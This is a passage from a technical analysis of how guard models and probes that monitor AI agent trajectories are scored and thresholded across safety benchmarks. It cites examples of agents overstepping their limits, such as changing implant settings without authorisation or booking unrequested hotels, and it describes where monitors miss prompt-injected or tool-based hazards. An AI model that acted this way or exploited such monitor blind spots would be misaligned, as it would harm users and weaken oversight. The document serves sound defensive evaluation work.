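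For the detector with 36 misses and 82 false alarms, d is 0.217, so q* is about 0.39. This is the best threshold only if those counts came from the best threshold. If they came from a threshold of 0.5, lowering it slightly would raise macro F1, as long as the newly flagged trajectories had probabilities above 0.39. The class scores would then change, and so would q*.

This process leads to a single answer when scores are true probabilities and vary smoothly. The detector flags the most suspicious trajectories first, so the probability that the next one is unsafe can only fall as the share flagged grows. Differentiating q* shows that wherever it equals this probability, it is rising at a rate of 1 − macro F1. The two can therefore meet only once, so macro F1 has a single peak.

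The formula gives q* = 0.5 when half the trajectories are unsafe and the detector makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms, because the two class scores are then equal. More generally, if the detector makes any errors, q* is 0.5 only if the base rate and the share flagged add up to 1. At a base rate of 20%, the detector would have to flag 80% of trajectories for q* to be 0.5. For a nearly perfect detector, q* is close to 0.5 at any base rate, because both class scores are close to 1.

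When unsafe trajectories are very rare and the detector flags few safe ones, the safe-class F1 is close to 1. The best threshold then approaches half the unsafe-class F1, as in Lipton and colleagues' theorem. When most trajectories are unsafe, the best threshold can be above 0.5, which is impossible when maximizing unsafe-class F1 alone. The earlier detector, which caught 675 of 750 unsafe trajectories and correctly labelled half of the 250 safe ones, has an F1 of 0.87 for the unsafe class and 0.56 for the safe class. At those counts q* is 0.66, so the detector should flag fewer trajectories if its current threshold is 0.5.

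Including the safe class also changes the best choice for a detector that gives every trajectory the same score. Such a detector must flag either every trajectory or none, and flagging none scores higher if fewer than half are unsafe. Binary macro F1 therefore avoids the incentive Lipton and colleagues found for rare labels, which is to flag everything.

### What 0.5 means after class weighting

So far a score of 0.5 has meant an even chance that the trajectory is unsafe. For some detectors, it means something else because of their training. Jiao and Anderson weight their probe's training data so that safe and unsafe trajectories have the same total weight within each benchmark. On AgentDojo, where 18% of trajectories are unsafe, each unsafe trajectory counts about 4.6 times as much as a safe one.

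With a base rate of p, this weighting multiplies the odds that a trajectory is unsafe by (1 − p)/p. A probe that fits the weighted data well therefore gives a score σ that satisfies

σ / (1 − σ) = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − p) / p].

At σ = 0.5 the left-hand side is 1, so q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) and q = p. The probe therefore flags every trajectory whose true probability of being unsafe is above the base rate. On AgentDojo alone, it would flag a trajectory with a 20% chance of being unsafe.

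The base rate p is the best threshold for balanced accuracy. Flagging one more trajectory with probability q of being unsafe raises the true positive rate in proportion to q/p and lowers the true negative rate in proportion to (1 − q)/(1 − p), so it improves balanced accuracy exactly when q is greater than p. The best threshold for macro F1, q*, is generally different. In the example with four groups, p is 0.16 and q* is about 0.36. A class-weighted version of that detector would score the groups at 0.92, 0.81, 0.63 and 0.14. A cut at 0.5 would flag the first three groups and give a macro F1 of 0.74, while a cut at 0.74 would flag only the first two and give 0.78.

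On the same data, a threshold of 0.5 is therefore too high for macro F1 if the scores are true probabilities, and too low if the developer weighted the two classes to count equally in training. Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories has the same effect as this weighting if unsafe trajectories are less common in the data the detector then runs on.

The difference is probably small for most of Jiao and Anderson's results, because between 41% and 53% of trajectories are unsafe in five of their six benchmarks, which puts the base rate close to 0.5. AgentDojo is the exception, and their Qwen3-4B probe has its lowest macro F1 there, at 65.1%. The threshold may contribute to this, but so may the difficulty of the benchmark, in which the evidence of harm is the source of an instruction. The algebra is also only approximate for this probe, because it is a regularised linear model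 fitted to all six benchmarks at once. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore match each benchmark's own base rate only if the activations indicate which benchmark a trajectory belongs to.

### When one flagged turn is enough

Some guards cannot take a whole trajectory as input. ShieldGemma accepts at most 8,192 tokens, so the evaluation in *AgentDoG* splits each trajectory into turns, each made up of a user message and the agent's response, and gives the guard one turn at a time. If the guard flags any turn, the whole trajectory counts as unsafe. This is equivalent to comparing the highest turn score with the threshold.

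False alarms build up under this rule. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns, and its errors on different turns are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of nine harmless turns is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37.

To bring the false positive rate for whole trajectories back to 5%, the guard could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of turns, which would require a much higher threshold on each turn. Errors on different turns may well be related, for instance if the guard flags a topic that runs through the whole conversation. With a 5% false positive rate per turn, the rate for whole trajectories could range from 5%, if the same trajectories triggered a false alarm on every turn, to 45%, if no two false alarms fell in the same trajectory.

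A guard could also have a higher false positive rate on one benchmark than another simply because the trajectories are longer. *AgentDoG* reports an average of 5.28 turns per trajectory in R-Judge and 8.97 in the 500-trajectory version of ATBench it uses. If a guard has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each turn, and its errors are independent, a safe trajectory has a 23% chance of being flagged if it has five turns and a 37% chance if it has nine.

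Recall also rises, partly because of false alarms. If one of nine turns is harmful, and the guard catches harmful turns 60% of the time and wrongly flags harmless ones 5% of the time, it flags the trajectory with probability 1 − 0.40 × 0.95⁸, or 73%. The 13 percentage points above 60% come from cases where the guard misses the harmful turn but flags a harmless one. These cases count as true positives because the label covers the whole trajectory.

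The any-turn rule can also miss risk that is spread over many turns. Suppose each of nine turns independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The chance that at least one is unsafe is 61%, but each turn's 10% is well below the 0.5 threshold, so the guard labels the trajectory safe. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to each turn is therefore not equivalent to applying it to the whole trajectory, even if every turn's score is a true probability.

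The 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma rarely flagged trajectories on ATBench, even though it had several chances to flag each one. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 7 of the 250 unsafe trajectories and 2 of the 250 safe ones. A lower threshold might help if its scores separate safe turns from unsafe ones, but the counts do not show whether they do.

A similar problem arises when a detector monitors an agent during a run and can stop it at any step. Jiao and Anderson describe a run in which a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant. The agent reads reports of headaches and muscle twitching, then changes the stimulation settings without asking for authorisation. TACIT scored the opening request at 0.81, before the agent had done anything, and its scores stayed above the threshold to the end. A live monitor with that threshold would have stopped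 the agent at the request. The trajectory was unsafe, but Jiao and Anderson point out that similar requests appear in trajectories where the agent refuses, which are labelled safe. They note that earlier work on monitoring a model's reasoning used a looser threshold at the start and a tighter one later, and they leave calibration at each step of an agent's run to future work.

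## What published studies report, and why they leave thresholds alone

Researchers who test detectors on agent trajectories usually report an F1 score, but they differ in which one they report, and few of them choose a threshold. Yuan and colleagues, who built R-Judge, and Li and colleagues, who built ATBench, report the F1 of the unsafe class. So does *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a guard to select the relevant rules from a library of safety policies before it judges a trajectory. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that can check a tool call before the agent makes it. The paper reports accuracy and an F1 that behaves like unsafe-class F1, since guards that flag very little score close to zero on it.

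Two other benchmarks go beyond the F1 of a single class. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains trajectories in which an agent goes wrong although nobody attacks it, for example by booking a hotel when the user only asked for a comparison. It reports F1 for the safe class, F1 for the unsafe class and their average. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,264 trajectories labelled for anomalies in how the agent worked, such as ignoring an error, even if it finished the task.

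| Study | Main score | How a detector reaches its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Unsafe-class F1 | One-word answer from an LLM judge |
| Li and colleagues | Unsafe-class F1 | The guard's or judge's own verdict |
| Wang and colleagues | Macro F1, with the F1 of each class | Guards' native prompts; one shared prompt for general models |
| Liu and colleagues | F1 of the anomalous class; macro F1 over six classes | A single label, with every label except "normal" counted as anomalous |
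| Jiang and colleagues | Unsafe-class F1, averaged over six benchmarks | Released verdicts; a fixed threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma |
| Zheng and colleagues | Accuracy and F1, apparently of the unsafe class | The guard's safe or unsafe judgment |
| Jiao and Anderson | Macro F1, averaged over six benchmarks | Released rules for guards; 0.5 for the plain probe; a threshold chosen on validation data for the refined detectors |

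Only two of these seven studies use macro F1 to mean the average over a safe and an unsafe class. Liu and colleagues average over six classes, "normal" and five types of anomaly, and their best detector, a fine-tuned version of the open model Gemma 3 12B, has a macro F1 of 0.40. According to their table of errors, it caught 318 of 391 anomalous trajectories and wrongly flagged 164 of 2,255 normal ones, which gives a two-class macro F1 of 0.84. The six-class score is much lower mainly because the detector hardly ever identifies the three rarest anomaly types correctly, and each counts for a sixth of the average.

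Jiao and Anderson give class imbalance as their reason for using macro F1, but this applies mainly to AgentDojo, since their other five benchmarks are close to balanced. Habit may also have played a part, since macro F1 was common in text classification long before anyone tested guards on agents, though none of these papers mentions this as a reason.

A benchmark's make-up can also rule out macro F1. AgentHazard, one of the six benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues use, contains 2,653 unsafe trajectories and no safe ones. If a detector labels even one of them safe, its safe-class F1 is zero and its macro F1 cannot exceed 0.5. Unsafe-class F1 still reflects recall, but as Jiang and colleagues point out, such a benchmark cannot test for false alarms.

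### How the choice of F1 changes the ranking

Wang and colleagues tested six guards on 400 unsafe and 136 safe synthetic trajectories. Their results show most clearly how the choice of measure changes a guard's score, because each guard's scores are all computed from the same verdicts. Scores for three of the guards appear below as percentages, with the two constant verdicts added for comparison.

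| Detector | Macro F1 | Unsafe-class F1 | Safe-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 53.2 | 78.3 | 28.1 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 48.3 | 84.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 21.6 | 2.5 | 40.8 |
| Always unsafe | 42.7 | 85.5 | 0 |
| Always safe | 20.2 | 0 | 40.5 |

Of the guards, ShieldAgent has the highest macro F1, AgentDoG-Qwen-7B the highest unsafe-class F1 and Qwen3Guard-8B the highest safe-class F1. The last two lead because they give almost every trajectory the same verdict. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B correctly clears only 7% of the safe trajectories, and its unsafe-class F1 is slightly below what it would get by flagging everything. Macro F1 ranks the guards more sensibly here, although even ShieldAgent scores only about ten points higher than the better of two constant verdicts, labeling everything safe or everything unsafe.

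Jiang and colleagues compare their guard, RePolicy-4B, with 19 other systems. From their counts, one can calculate that a detector that flags everything would have an unsafe-class F1 of 66.7 on ATBench, 72.2 on R-Judge, 79.1 on OpenAgentSafety, 70.6 on ASSEBench, 90.2 on HINTBench and 100 on AgentHazard, for an average of 79.8. Only three of the 19 systems have a higher average: Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 84.2, GPT-5.4 at 83.1 and GLM-5.1 at 81.1. The best of the specialised guards, AgentDoG-4B, averages 79.7. RePolicy-4B has the highest average, 88.2, but it scores 62.8 on OpenAgentSafety, well below the 79.1 from flagging everything. Every other system in the main comparison also scores below 79.1 on that benchmark.

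A detector can score below this floor and still be useful. One that catches half the unsafe trajectories with no false alarms has an unsafe-class F1 of only 67, but its flags help distinguish unsafe trajectories from safe ones, which flagging everything does not. Readers still need to know the floor to interpret a score, and none of the averages in the comparison is reported with one.

### One guard, three scores

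Published scores for Qwen3Guard on ATBench look contradictory. Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 7.3% for the version with eight billion parameters, while Jiao and Anderson report a macro F1 of 36.8% for the version with four billion. (Li and colleagues also report 7.3% on ATBench, but for LlamaGuard3-8B.)

Most of this gap comes from the measure. Zheng and colleagues also give the guard's accuracy, 53.2%, so 46.8% of its verdicts were errors. If the F1 is for the unsafe class, then as shares of the test set

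2TP / (2TP + 0.468) = 0.073,

which gives TP = 0.018. The true negatives make up the rest of the accuracy, 0.514. The safe-class F1 is therefore 1.028 / (1.028 + 0.468), or 0.69, and the macro F1 is about 0.38. That is within two points of what Jiao and Anderson found for the smaller version. The two groups agree that the guard flags almost nothing, since a detector that always answers "safe" would have a macro F1 of about 0.33 on ATBench.

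The same calculation works for AgentDoG-4B, which both groups tested. Zheng and colleagues' table lists an accuracy of 61.9% and an F1 of 68.8%, which imply a macro F1 of about 60%. Jiao and Anderson measured 61.3% on the full benchmark.

The choice of measure cannot explain the results of Jiang and colleagues, who also use unsafe-class F1 but report 66.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B on ATBench. Four systems appear in both their study and that of Zheng and colleagues, on two shared benchmarks (F1 in %):

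| System | ATBench, Zheng and colleagues | ATBench, Jiang and colleagues | R-Judge, Zheng and colleagues | R-Judge, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 32.3 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 68.8 | 87.9 | 90.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 7.3 | 66.8 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

On ATBench, all four systems score 19 to 60 points higher in the study by Jiang and colleagues than in the one by Zheng and colleagues. A gap that affects every system probably comes from something they share, such as the version of the benchmark or the way the researchers wrote out the trajectories. The two groups may have used different releases. The accuracy and F1 that Zheng and colleagues report for Qwen3Guard are only possible together if at least 51% of the trajectories were safe, while Jiang and colleagues used 500 safe and 500 unsafe trajectories.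 A difference in class balance this small could not explain the gap in scores.

On R-Judge, by contrast, three systems score 5 to 10 points lower in the study by Jiang and colleagues, and Qwen3Guard-8B scores 34 points higher. The most likely explanation is the input format. Qwen3Guard can judge either a user's prompt or a model's response to it, and neither format was designed for a record of tool calls. For the 8B version, Jiang and colleagues put the whole trajectory into a single user message. The guard therefore classifies the agent's run as a user's request, and may flag hostile text in it whether or not the agent obeyed. For the 4B version, they put the user's messages in the prompt and everything else in the response, and this version scored lower than the 8B version on all six benchmarks. Because the two versions differed in both size and input format, the comparison cannot show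 which difference mattered.

### Detectors that output only a verdict

Liu and colleagues say they did not vary the threshold because their detectors output labels without scores. They advise choosing the threshold for detectors that do give a score on validation data separate from their 300 human-labelled test trajectories.

The argument is strongest for commercial models. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 through an interface that returned a short structured answer naming the type of anomaly, so there was no score to compare with a threshold. A researcher could run the model many times on the same trajectory and use the share of "anomalous" answers as a score, but this would multiply the cost, and each answer already used about 320 reasoning tokens.

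The argument is much weaker for open models. The Gemma detector outputs one of six symbols, and anyone who runs it can read the probability of each. One minus the probability of "normal" is a score for the trajectory. This score would be especially useful because the problem described earlier for Qwen3Guard's three labels is worse with six. The detector can output "normal" even when the combined probability of an anomaly approaches five sixths.

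Researchers sometimes have a continuous score and still leave the threshold alone, as Jiang and colleagues did with ShieldGemma. For each of the 7,369 trajectories, they compute the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the end of the guard's prompt, rescale them to add up to one, and flag the trajectory if "Yes" reaches 0.5. The guard's unsafe-class F1 was 3.0% on HINTBench and 2.1% on OpenAgentSafety, so it flagged almost none of the unsafe trajectories. An AUROC from the same scores would have shown whether the guard could not distinguish safe from unsafe trajectories or merely had its threshold in the wrong place.

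Token probabilities are less useful when a guard writes an analysis before its label, as RePolicy-4B and AgentDoG 1.5 do. The analysis may already have determined the label, so the probability of "unsafe" is likely to be close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.3 would then give nearly the same verdicts as a threshold of 0.7. This is a better reason for leaving the threshold alone than the lack of a score, though none of these studies gives it.

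Researchers can also shift a judge's verdicts through its instructions. Wang and colleagues instructed general models to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt, because "missing a real risk is worse than a false alarm". Like a threshold, this instruction weighs one kind of error against the other, but without a number. The specialised guards used their own prompts, which had no such instruction, so the two groups of systems worked under different decision rules. Even with the same prompt, the general models differed in how readily they flagged trajectories as unsafe. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of unsafe trajectories and cleared 60% of safe ones, while Qwen3-14B caught 26% and cleared 99%.

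A prompt can make a model better at separating the two classes, as well as shift the balance between the two errors. When Liu and colleagues added their full guide to the anomaly types, GPT-5.4's precision on the human-labelled trajectories rose from 0.17 to 0.41. Its recall rose from 0.84 to 0.88, a difference of one trajectory among the 25 anomalous ones. Changing the threshold alone could have raised either precision or recall, but it cannot cut false alarms while catching more anomalies, so the guide must have helped the model tell the two classes apart.

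### Testing a guard as its users receive it

Several groups want to know how a guard performs as released. Jiao and Anderson follow each guard's official evaluation pipeline, including its template and its rules for reading the label. Wang and colleagues say their test measures how well guards transfer off the shelf, not what a guard adapted to the task could achieve. Jiang and colleagues say they ran the released checkpoints without calibrating them on the benchmarks.

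There is a good case for leaving thresholds alone. Many users will install a guard and read its label without ever looking at a probability, so a badly placed threshold is a real fault in the product. A fixed rule also limits researchers' freedom to favour their own system, because they cannot tune its threshold more carefully than those of its rivals.

However, guards made for chat are released without a rule for agent trajectories, so researchers have to invent part of the procedure. Jiang and colleagues decided which parts of a run counted as the user's request, inserted a placeholder when there was no request, and cut the middle out of trajectories that exceeded a guard's limit. They also had to decide whether Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counted as safe or unsafe, which is like choosing between two threshold settings. Like Jiao and Anderson, they counted it as unsafe. After these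 changes, leaving the final cut-off alone preserves only a small part of the original product.

Whether to leave thresholds alone also depends on the study's purpose. A score under the released rule can help a buyer choose which guard to install today, but it cannot show whether a guard has learned to recognise unsafe tool use, which is a scientific question. Jiao and Anderson address both questions, using macro F1 for the buyer's and a comparison of paired trajectories, which needs no threshold, for the scientific one. They also rescored the three guards with thresholds chosen on separate labelled data, which raised the average macro F1 of each.

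### Too few labelled trajectories to spare

Threshold calibration requires labelled trajectories that can't then be used for testing, and benchmark builders often publish only a test set. This could explain why these studies didn't calibrate thresholds, although none of them gives it as a reason. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used all 7,369 benchmark trajectories only for evaluation.

Setting aside trajectories for calibration makes a small benchmark even smaller. HINTBench has 136 safe synthetic trajectories. If a researcher reserved a fifth of them, the calibration set would contain about 27 safe trajectories. Each one would change the measured false positive rate by almost four percentage points, so the threshold would depend on a few cases.

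A random split can also leak information between the calibration and test sets. Wang and colleagues made their unsafe trajectories by inserting errors into safe ones, so a safe trajectory could end up in the calibration set and its unsafe version in the test set. The test results would then overstate how well the threshold works, because the researcher had chosen it using near-copies of the test cases.

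Jiao and Anderson show that both problems are manageable. They split every benchmark themselves, using 80% for training and validation and 20% for testing, and kept trajectories with the same scenario and request on the same side of the split. This left small test sets of 116 trajectories for R-Judge and 200 for ATBench. The 95% margin of error for their probe on R-Judge is about four points either way. A researcher who only needs to set a threshold could avoid most of this loss of precision by calibrating on four fifths of the benchmark, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every trajectory has been tested once.

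### Fear of tuning on the test set

A threshold chosen on the test data makes a detector look better than it is. For example, a detector whose scores are pure noise has an expected balanced accuracy of 50% at any fixed threshold. But on a test set of 100 unsafe and 100 safe trajectories, some threshold will separate the classes slightly better by luck. If the researcher picks the best threshold after seeing the labels, the balanced accuracy averages about 54%. With 500 trajectories of each class, it averages about 52%.

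This is a sound reason not to tune on the test set, but it doesn't rule out tuning on other data, which is presumably why Liu and colleagues ask for a separate validation split. Scores can still be inflated with a fixed threshold, because researchers make many other choices that can fit the test set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their main test set also guided their choice of training schedule and checkpoint, so their headline F1 of 0.73 may be too high even though they never adjusted a threshold.

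### Setting the balance during training

Some developers change the balance between misses and false alarms by retraining the guard. Zheng and colleagues found that after its first stage of training, StepGuard flagged too much and was far less accurate on safe examples than on unsafe ones. In the second stage they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the guard for judging labelled examples correctly. At each step they compared its results on the two classes and gave more weight to the one with lower accuracy. The gap in accuracy was 8 points with this weighting, compared with 13 points for the same training without it.

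The effect carried over to working agents, which completed up to 6.7 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks with the reweighted guard, while attacks succeeded at most 0.3 points more often. Adjusting a threshold could have produced some of that shift with almost no effort. Zheng and colleagues compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, not with an adjusted threshold, so it is unclear how much more their method adds. A balance set in training is also hard to change later. A hospital and a games company may want different trade-offs, and with a threshold each could set its own in seconds.

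Liu and colleagues shifted the balance by discarding normal trajectories from their training data. About one in seven training trajectories was anomalous at first, and they stopped when about two normal ones remained for each anomalous one. This roughly tripled the odds of an anomaly. By the rule for class weighting in the previous section, a two-class detector that learned these odds would give a score of 0.5 to a trajectory with a true probability of 0.25 of being anomalous. Their detector has six classes, so this figure is only a guide, but the share of test trajectories it flagged did rise, from 12.4% to 17.4%. F1 increased slightly, from 0.707 to 0.714.

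The same paper describes the advantage of its fine-tuned detector as better calibration, in the sense that the detector flags a more realistic share of trajectories. In the test set, 14.8% of trajectories were anomalous; GPT-5.4 flagged 41.6% and the fine-tuned Gemma flagged 18.2%. Both caught 81% of the anomalies, but GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 35% of normal trajectories and Gemma about 7%. Raising a threshold enough to remove that many false alarms would normally lower recall too. Because Gemma's recall was equal, it separates the two classes better, which is a more valuable improvement than a well-placed threshold.

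### One threshold for every benchmark

Jiao and Anderson present a single threshold as a strength of their detector. They averaged the absolute difference between precision and recall on the unsafe class over the six benchmarks. Their Qwen3-4B probe had an average gap of 0.08. Among the guards, AgentDoG-4B had the smallest gap, at 0.24, and Qwen3Guard-4B had the largest, at 0.90. LlamaGuard3-8B had a gap of 0.49. On TraceSafe, where many of the hazards lie in how an agent uses its tools, every trajectory that Qwen3Guard-4B flagged was unsafe, but it flagged fewer than 1% of the unsafe ones.

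A single decision rule is more practical than a separate threshold for each benchmark, because a company that monitors its agents does not receive trajectories sorted by benchmark. If a detector needs a different threshold for each kind of task, someone has to identify the kind of task first. Tuning the threshold separately for six benchmarks could therefore make a detector look more reliable than it would be at such a company.

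The comparison still favours the probe. It was trained with class weighting on all six benchmarks, which is partly why a single threshold of 0.5 works reasonably well on each of them. The guards' developers set their decision rules using other data, and for two of the three guards, those rules were meant for chat.

Jiao and Anderson's best results also depend on a tuned threshold. For their refined detectors, which combine several probes or read several layers of the model, they selected the threshold on validation data from all six benchmarks together. The headline comparison of 86.2% with 62.3% for the strongest guard is therefore between a detector with a calibrated threshold and a guard with its released rule.

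A single rule can still be calibrated, as those refined detectors show. A researcher could also give each guard one threshold, chosen on the same pooled validation data and applied unchanged to every benchmark. Jiao and Anderson report each guard under its released rule and with a separate threshold for each benchmark, but not with one threshold across all benchmarks, which would be the closest match to how they treat their own best detector.

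## The same guards scored with released and with calibrated thresholds

Jiao and Anderson scored three guards twice on the same test trajectories, once with each guard's released decision rule and once with a threshold they chose on separate labelled trajectories. The guards' weights and inputs stayed the same, so the two scores differ only in how the guard's output is converted to a verdict.

The trajectories came from six benchmarks, three of which (R-Judge, ATBench and AgentDojo) appeared in earlier sections. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests guards on records of agents that call tools over several steps, and each unsafe record is an altered copy of a safe one. ASSEBench has one part on safety and one on security. OpenAgentSafety contains runs by five agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, in real tool environments.

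| Benchmark | Trajectories | Unsafe | Test set | Macro F1 of always answering "safe" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 | 53% | 116 | 32.1 |
| TraceSafe | 2,250 | 48% | 449 | 34.2 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 50% | 200 | 33.5 |
| ASSEBench | 2,293 | 53% | 455 | 32.0 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 1,298 | 41% | 259 | 37.1 |
| AgentDojo | 2,075 | 18% | 421 | 45.1 |
| All six | 9,487 | 42% | 1,900 | 35.7 (mean) |

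The last column follows from each benchmark's base rate and is the floor for a guard that flags nothing.

To calibrate a guard, Jiao and Anderson used the probability of its unsafe label as a score. For Qwen3Guard-4B, the score also included the probability of "controversial". They set each benchmark's threshold on the 80% of its trajectories outside the test set, which ranged from 455 labelled trajectories for R-Judge to 1,838 for ASSEBench.

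They compared the guards with the simplest version of TACIT, the linear probe described earlier, which has a threshold of 0.5 on every benchmark. These are the results for macro F1, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard-4B, released | Qwen3Guard-4B, calibrated | LlamaGuard3-8B, released | LlamaGuard3-8B, calibrated | AgentDoG-4B, released | AgentDoG-4B, calibrated | TACIT probe on Qwen3-4B, cut at 0.5 |
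|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 32.2 | 59.3 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| TraceSafe | 34.7 | 64.9 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 44.7 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| ATBench | 36.8 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 93.5 |
| ASSEBench | 43.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 38.2 | 48.2 | 35.9 | 46.0 | 43.3 | 45.9 | 67.9 |
| AgentDojo | 44.9 | 44.9 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 65.1 |
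| Mean | 38.4 | 54.4 | 52.2 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 80.7 |

Calibration raised the mean by 16.0 points for Qwen3Guard-4B, 8.7 for LlamaGuard3-8B and 3.2 for AgentDoG-4B. The best and worst guards were 23.9 points apart under the released rules and 11.1 points apart with calibrated thresholds, so more than half of the apparent difference in quality came from where their developers set the threshold.

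After calibration, the probe still leads the best guard by 15.2 points. A badly placed threshold therefore explains little of the probe's lead over AgentDoG-4B, which was 18.4 points before calibration. It explains more of the lead over Qwen3Guard-4B, which fell from 42.3 points to 26.3.

AgentDoG-4B probably gained least from calibration because its developers trained it on whole trajectories. The other two guards were built for chat moderation, and *AgentDoG* describes their task as judging the last speaker's output in a conversation. AgentDoG-4B flags too many trajectories on five of the six benchmarks, while Qwen3Guard-4B flags too few.

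### Guards that change places

The gains varied widely between benchmarks, which the means don't show. Qwen3Guard-4B gained 30.2 points on TraceSafe and nothing on AgentDojo. LlamaGuard3-8B gained 22.1 points on ATBench but only 0.8 on AgentDojo. AgentDoG-4B lost 0.1 points on ASSEBench, which can happen when the best threshold on the calibration data differs slightly from the best one on the test data.

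The guards' ranking also changed on TraceSafe. Under the released rules, LlamaGuard3-8B came first with 48.6, AgentDoG-4B second with 44.7 and Qwen3Guard-4B last with 34.7. After calibration, Qwen3Guard-4B came first with 64.9, followed by LlamaGuard3-8B with 60.0 and AgentDoG-4B with 52.3. For similar work, LlamaGuard3-8B would be the best of these guards to install unchanged, but a team with enough labelled trajectories to set a threshold should try Qwen3Guard-4B first.

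The order also changed on OpenAgentSafety, where AgentDoG-4B went from first to last and Qwen3Guard-4B from second to first. This probably means very little, because the three calibrated scores lie between 45.9 and 48.2, and the test set has only 259 trajectories, which gives the probe's score a 95% margin of error of almost six points. The order stayed the same on the other four benchmarks.

All three calibrated scores on OpenAgentSafety are also below 50. A detector that flags trajectories at random can reach a macro F1 of 50% if it flags a share equal to the base rate, so a guard with a well-chosen threshold should reach about 50 even if it scores trajectories at random. The guards fell slightly short of that, so there is no sign that they score unsafe OpenAgentSafety runs higher than safe ones. Across the table, 12 of the 18 released scores and 5 of the 18 calibrated ones are below 50.

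Qwen3Guard-4B's result on AgentDojo is harder to explain. It scored 44.9 under both thresholds, about what a detector would score there by always answering "safe". Randomly flagging 18% of the trajectories would have added about five points. The guard may have given nearly every trajectory the same tiny score, in which case no threshold would separate them well, or it may have given safe runs higher scores than unsafe ones. The calibrated threshold may also have been chosen to maximise something other than macro F1, since Jiao and Anderson do not specify the measure they used.

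AgentDojo is hard for a content guard because only the injected task's origin makes it unsafe to carry out. LlamaGuard3-8B still scored 62.5 under its released rule, close to the probe's 65.1.

That score may depend partly on which trajectories were in the test set. Jiao and Anderson also ran the guards, still under their released rules, on all the trajectories of each benchmark. LlamaGuard3-8B then scored 54.8 on AgentDojo, and Qwen3Guard-4B scored 43.5 on R-Judge, compared with 32.2 on the test set. These differences are larger than the paper's margins of error for its own detector. One likely reason is that trajectories with the same scenario and request stay together when the data is split, so a test set contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. The means over six benchmarks moved by at most 2.4 points for any guard, so a gain on a single benchmark, such as Qwen3Guard-4B's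 27.1 points on R-Judge, is less reliable than the mean gain.

### A threshold fault and a ranking fault

Under its released rule, Qwen3Guard-4B had a precision of 1.00 and a recall below 0.01 on TraceSafe. The test set has about 216 unsafe trajectories, so the guard flagged one or two of them and no safe ones, and its precision is based on only those flags. A single correct flag would give the macro F1 of 34.7 in the table.

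Qwen3Guard-4B flags so few trajectories because it has both a threshold fault and a ranking fault. Almost all of its scores lie below the threshold. It also doesn't score unsafe trajectories higher than safe ones, which no threshold can fix.

Changing the threshold raised the guard's macro F1 from 34.7 to 64.9, a gain of 30.2 points. About half of that gain required no ability to recognise unsafe runs, because random scores would also have risen to about 50 with a suitable threshold. The other 15 points came from information that was already in the guard's scores but that the released threshold did not use.

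Even with a calibrated threshold, a macro F1 of 64.9 on nearly balanced classes means that about a third of the guard's verdicts are wrong. Nearly all of the 35.1 points separating it from a perfect score are lost to poor ranking of the trajectories, since a threshold chosen on 1,801 calibration trajectories is unlikely to be far off. With its released threshold, the guard scored 42.8 points below the probe's 77.5. The threshold accounts for 71% of that gap and the ranking for 29%.

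Part of the ranking fault shows up in the paired test mentioned earlier, in which two trajectories have the same messages and final action and differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls. The test used 180 pairs from two of TraceSafe's twelve types of attack. In one pair, the agent passes a user's login details to a tool for posting on Twitter. The safe version of the tool names its inputs "username" and "password" and describes them. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and doesn't describe them, so the agent has no indication of which input is for the password.

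All three guards ranked these pairs no better than chance, but ranking them by the guards' internal activations gave the correct order for as many as 94%. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two versions, but this information is missing from the score used to produce a label, so a new threshold on that score cannot recover it. The guards did better on 258 pairs in which one agent said something harmful and the other did not, ranking more than 70% of them correctly.

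The two types of attack in the tool test make up a sixth of TraceSafe's unsafe trajectories. A guard that missed all of those and got everything else right would have a macro F1 of about 92. Missing them can therefore account for around eight of the 35 points by which Qwen3Guard-4B falls short of a perfect score after calibration. The rest must come from false alarms and from the other ten types, which include leaked passwords and injected instructions.

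### The case for the released rule

Jiao and Anderson report the scores with released thresholds in their main results and those with calibrated thresholds in an appendix. They compare finished guards because not every developer publishes its training examples, so nobody can train all the guards on the same data or check what each was trained on. They evaluate each guard as released and pair it with a TACIT readout of a general model from the same family.

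But a guard can be released with more than one rule. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. Jiao and Anderson used strict mode, the more sensitive of the two, and Qwen3Guard-4B still flagged almost nothing on TraceSafe.

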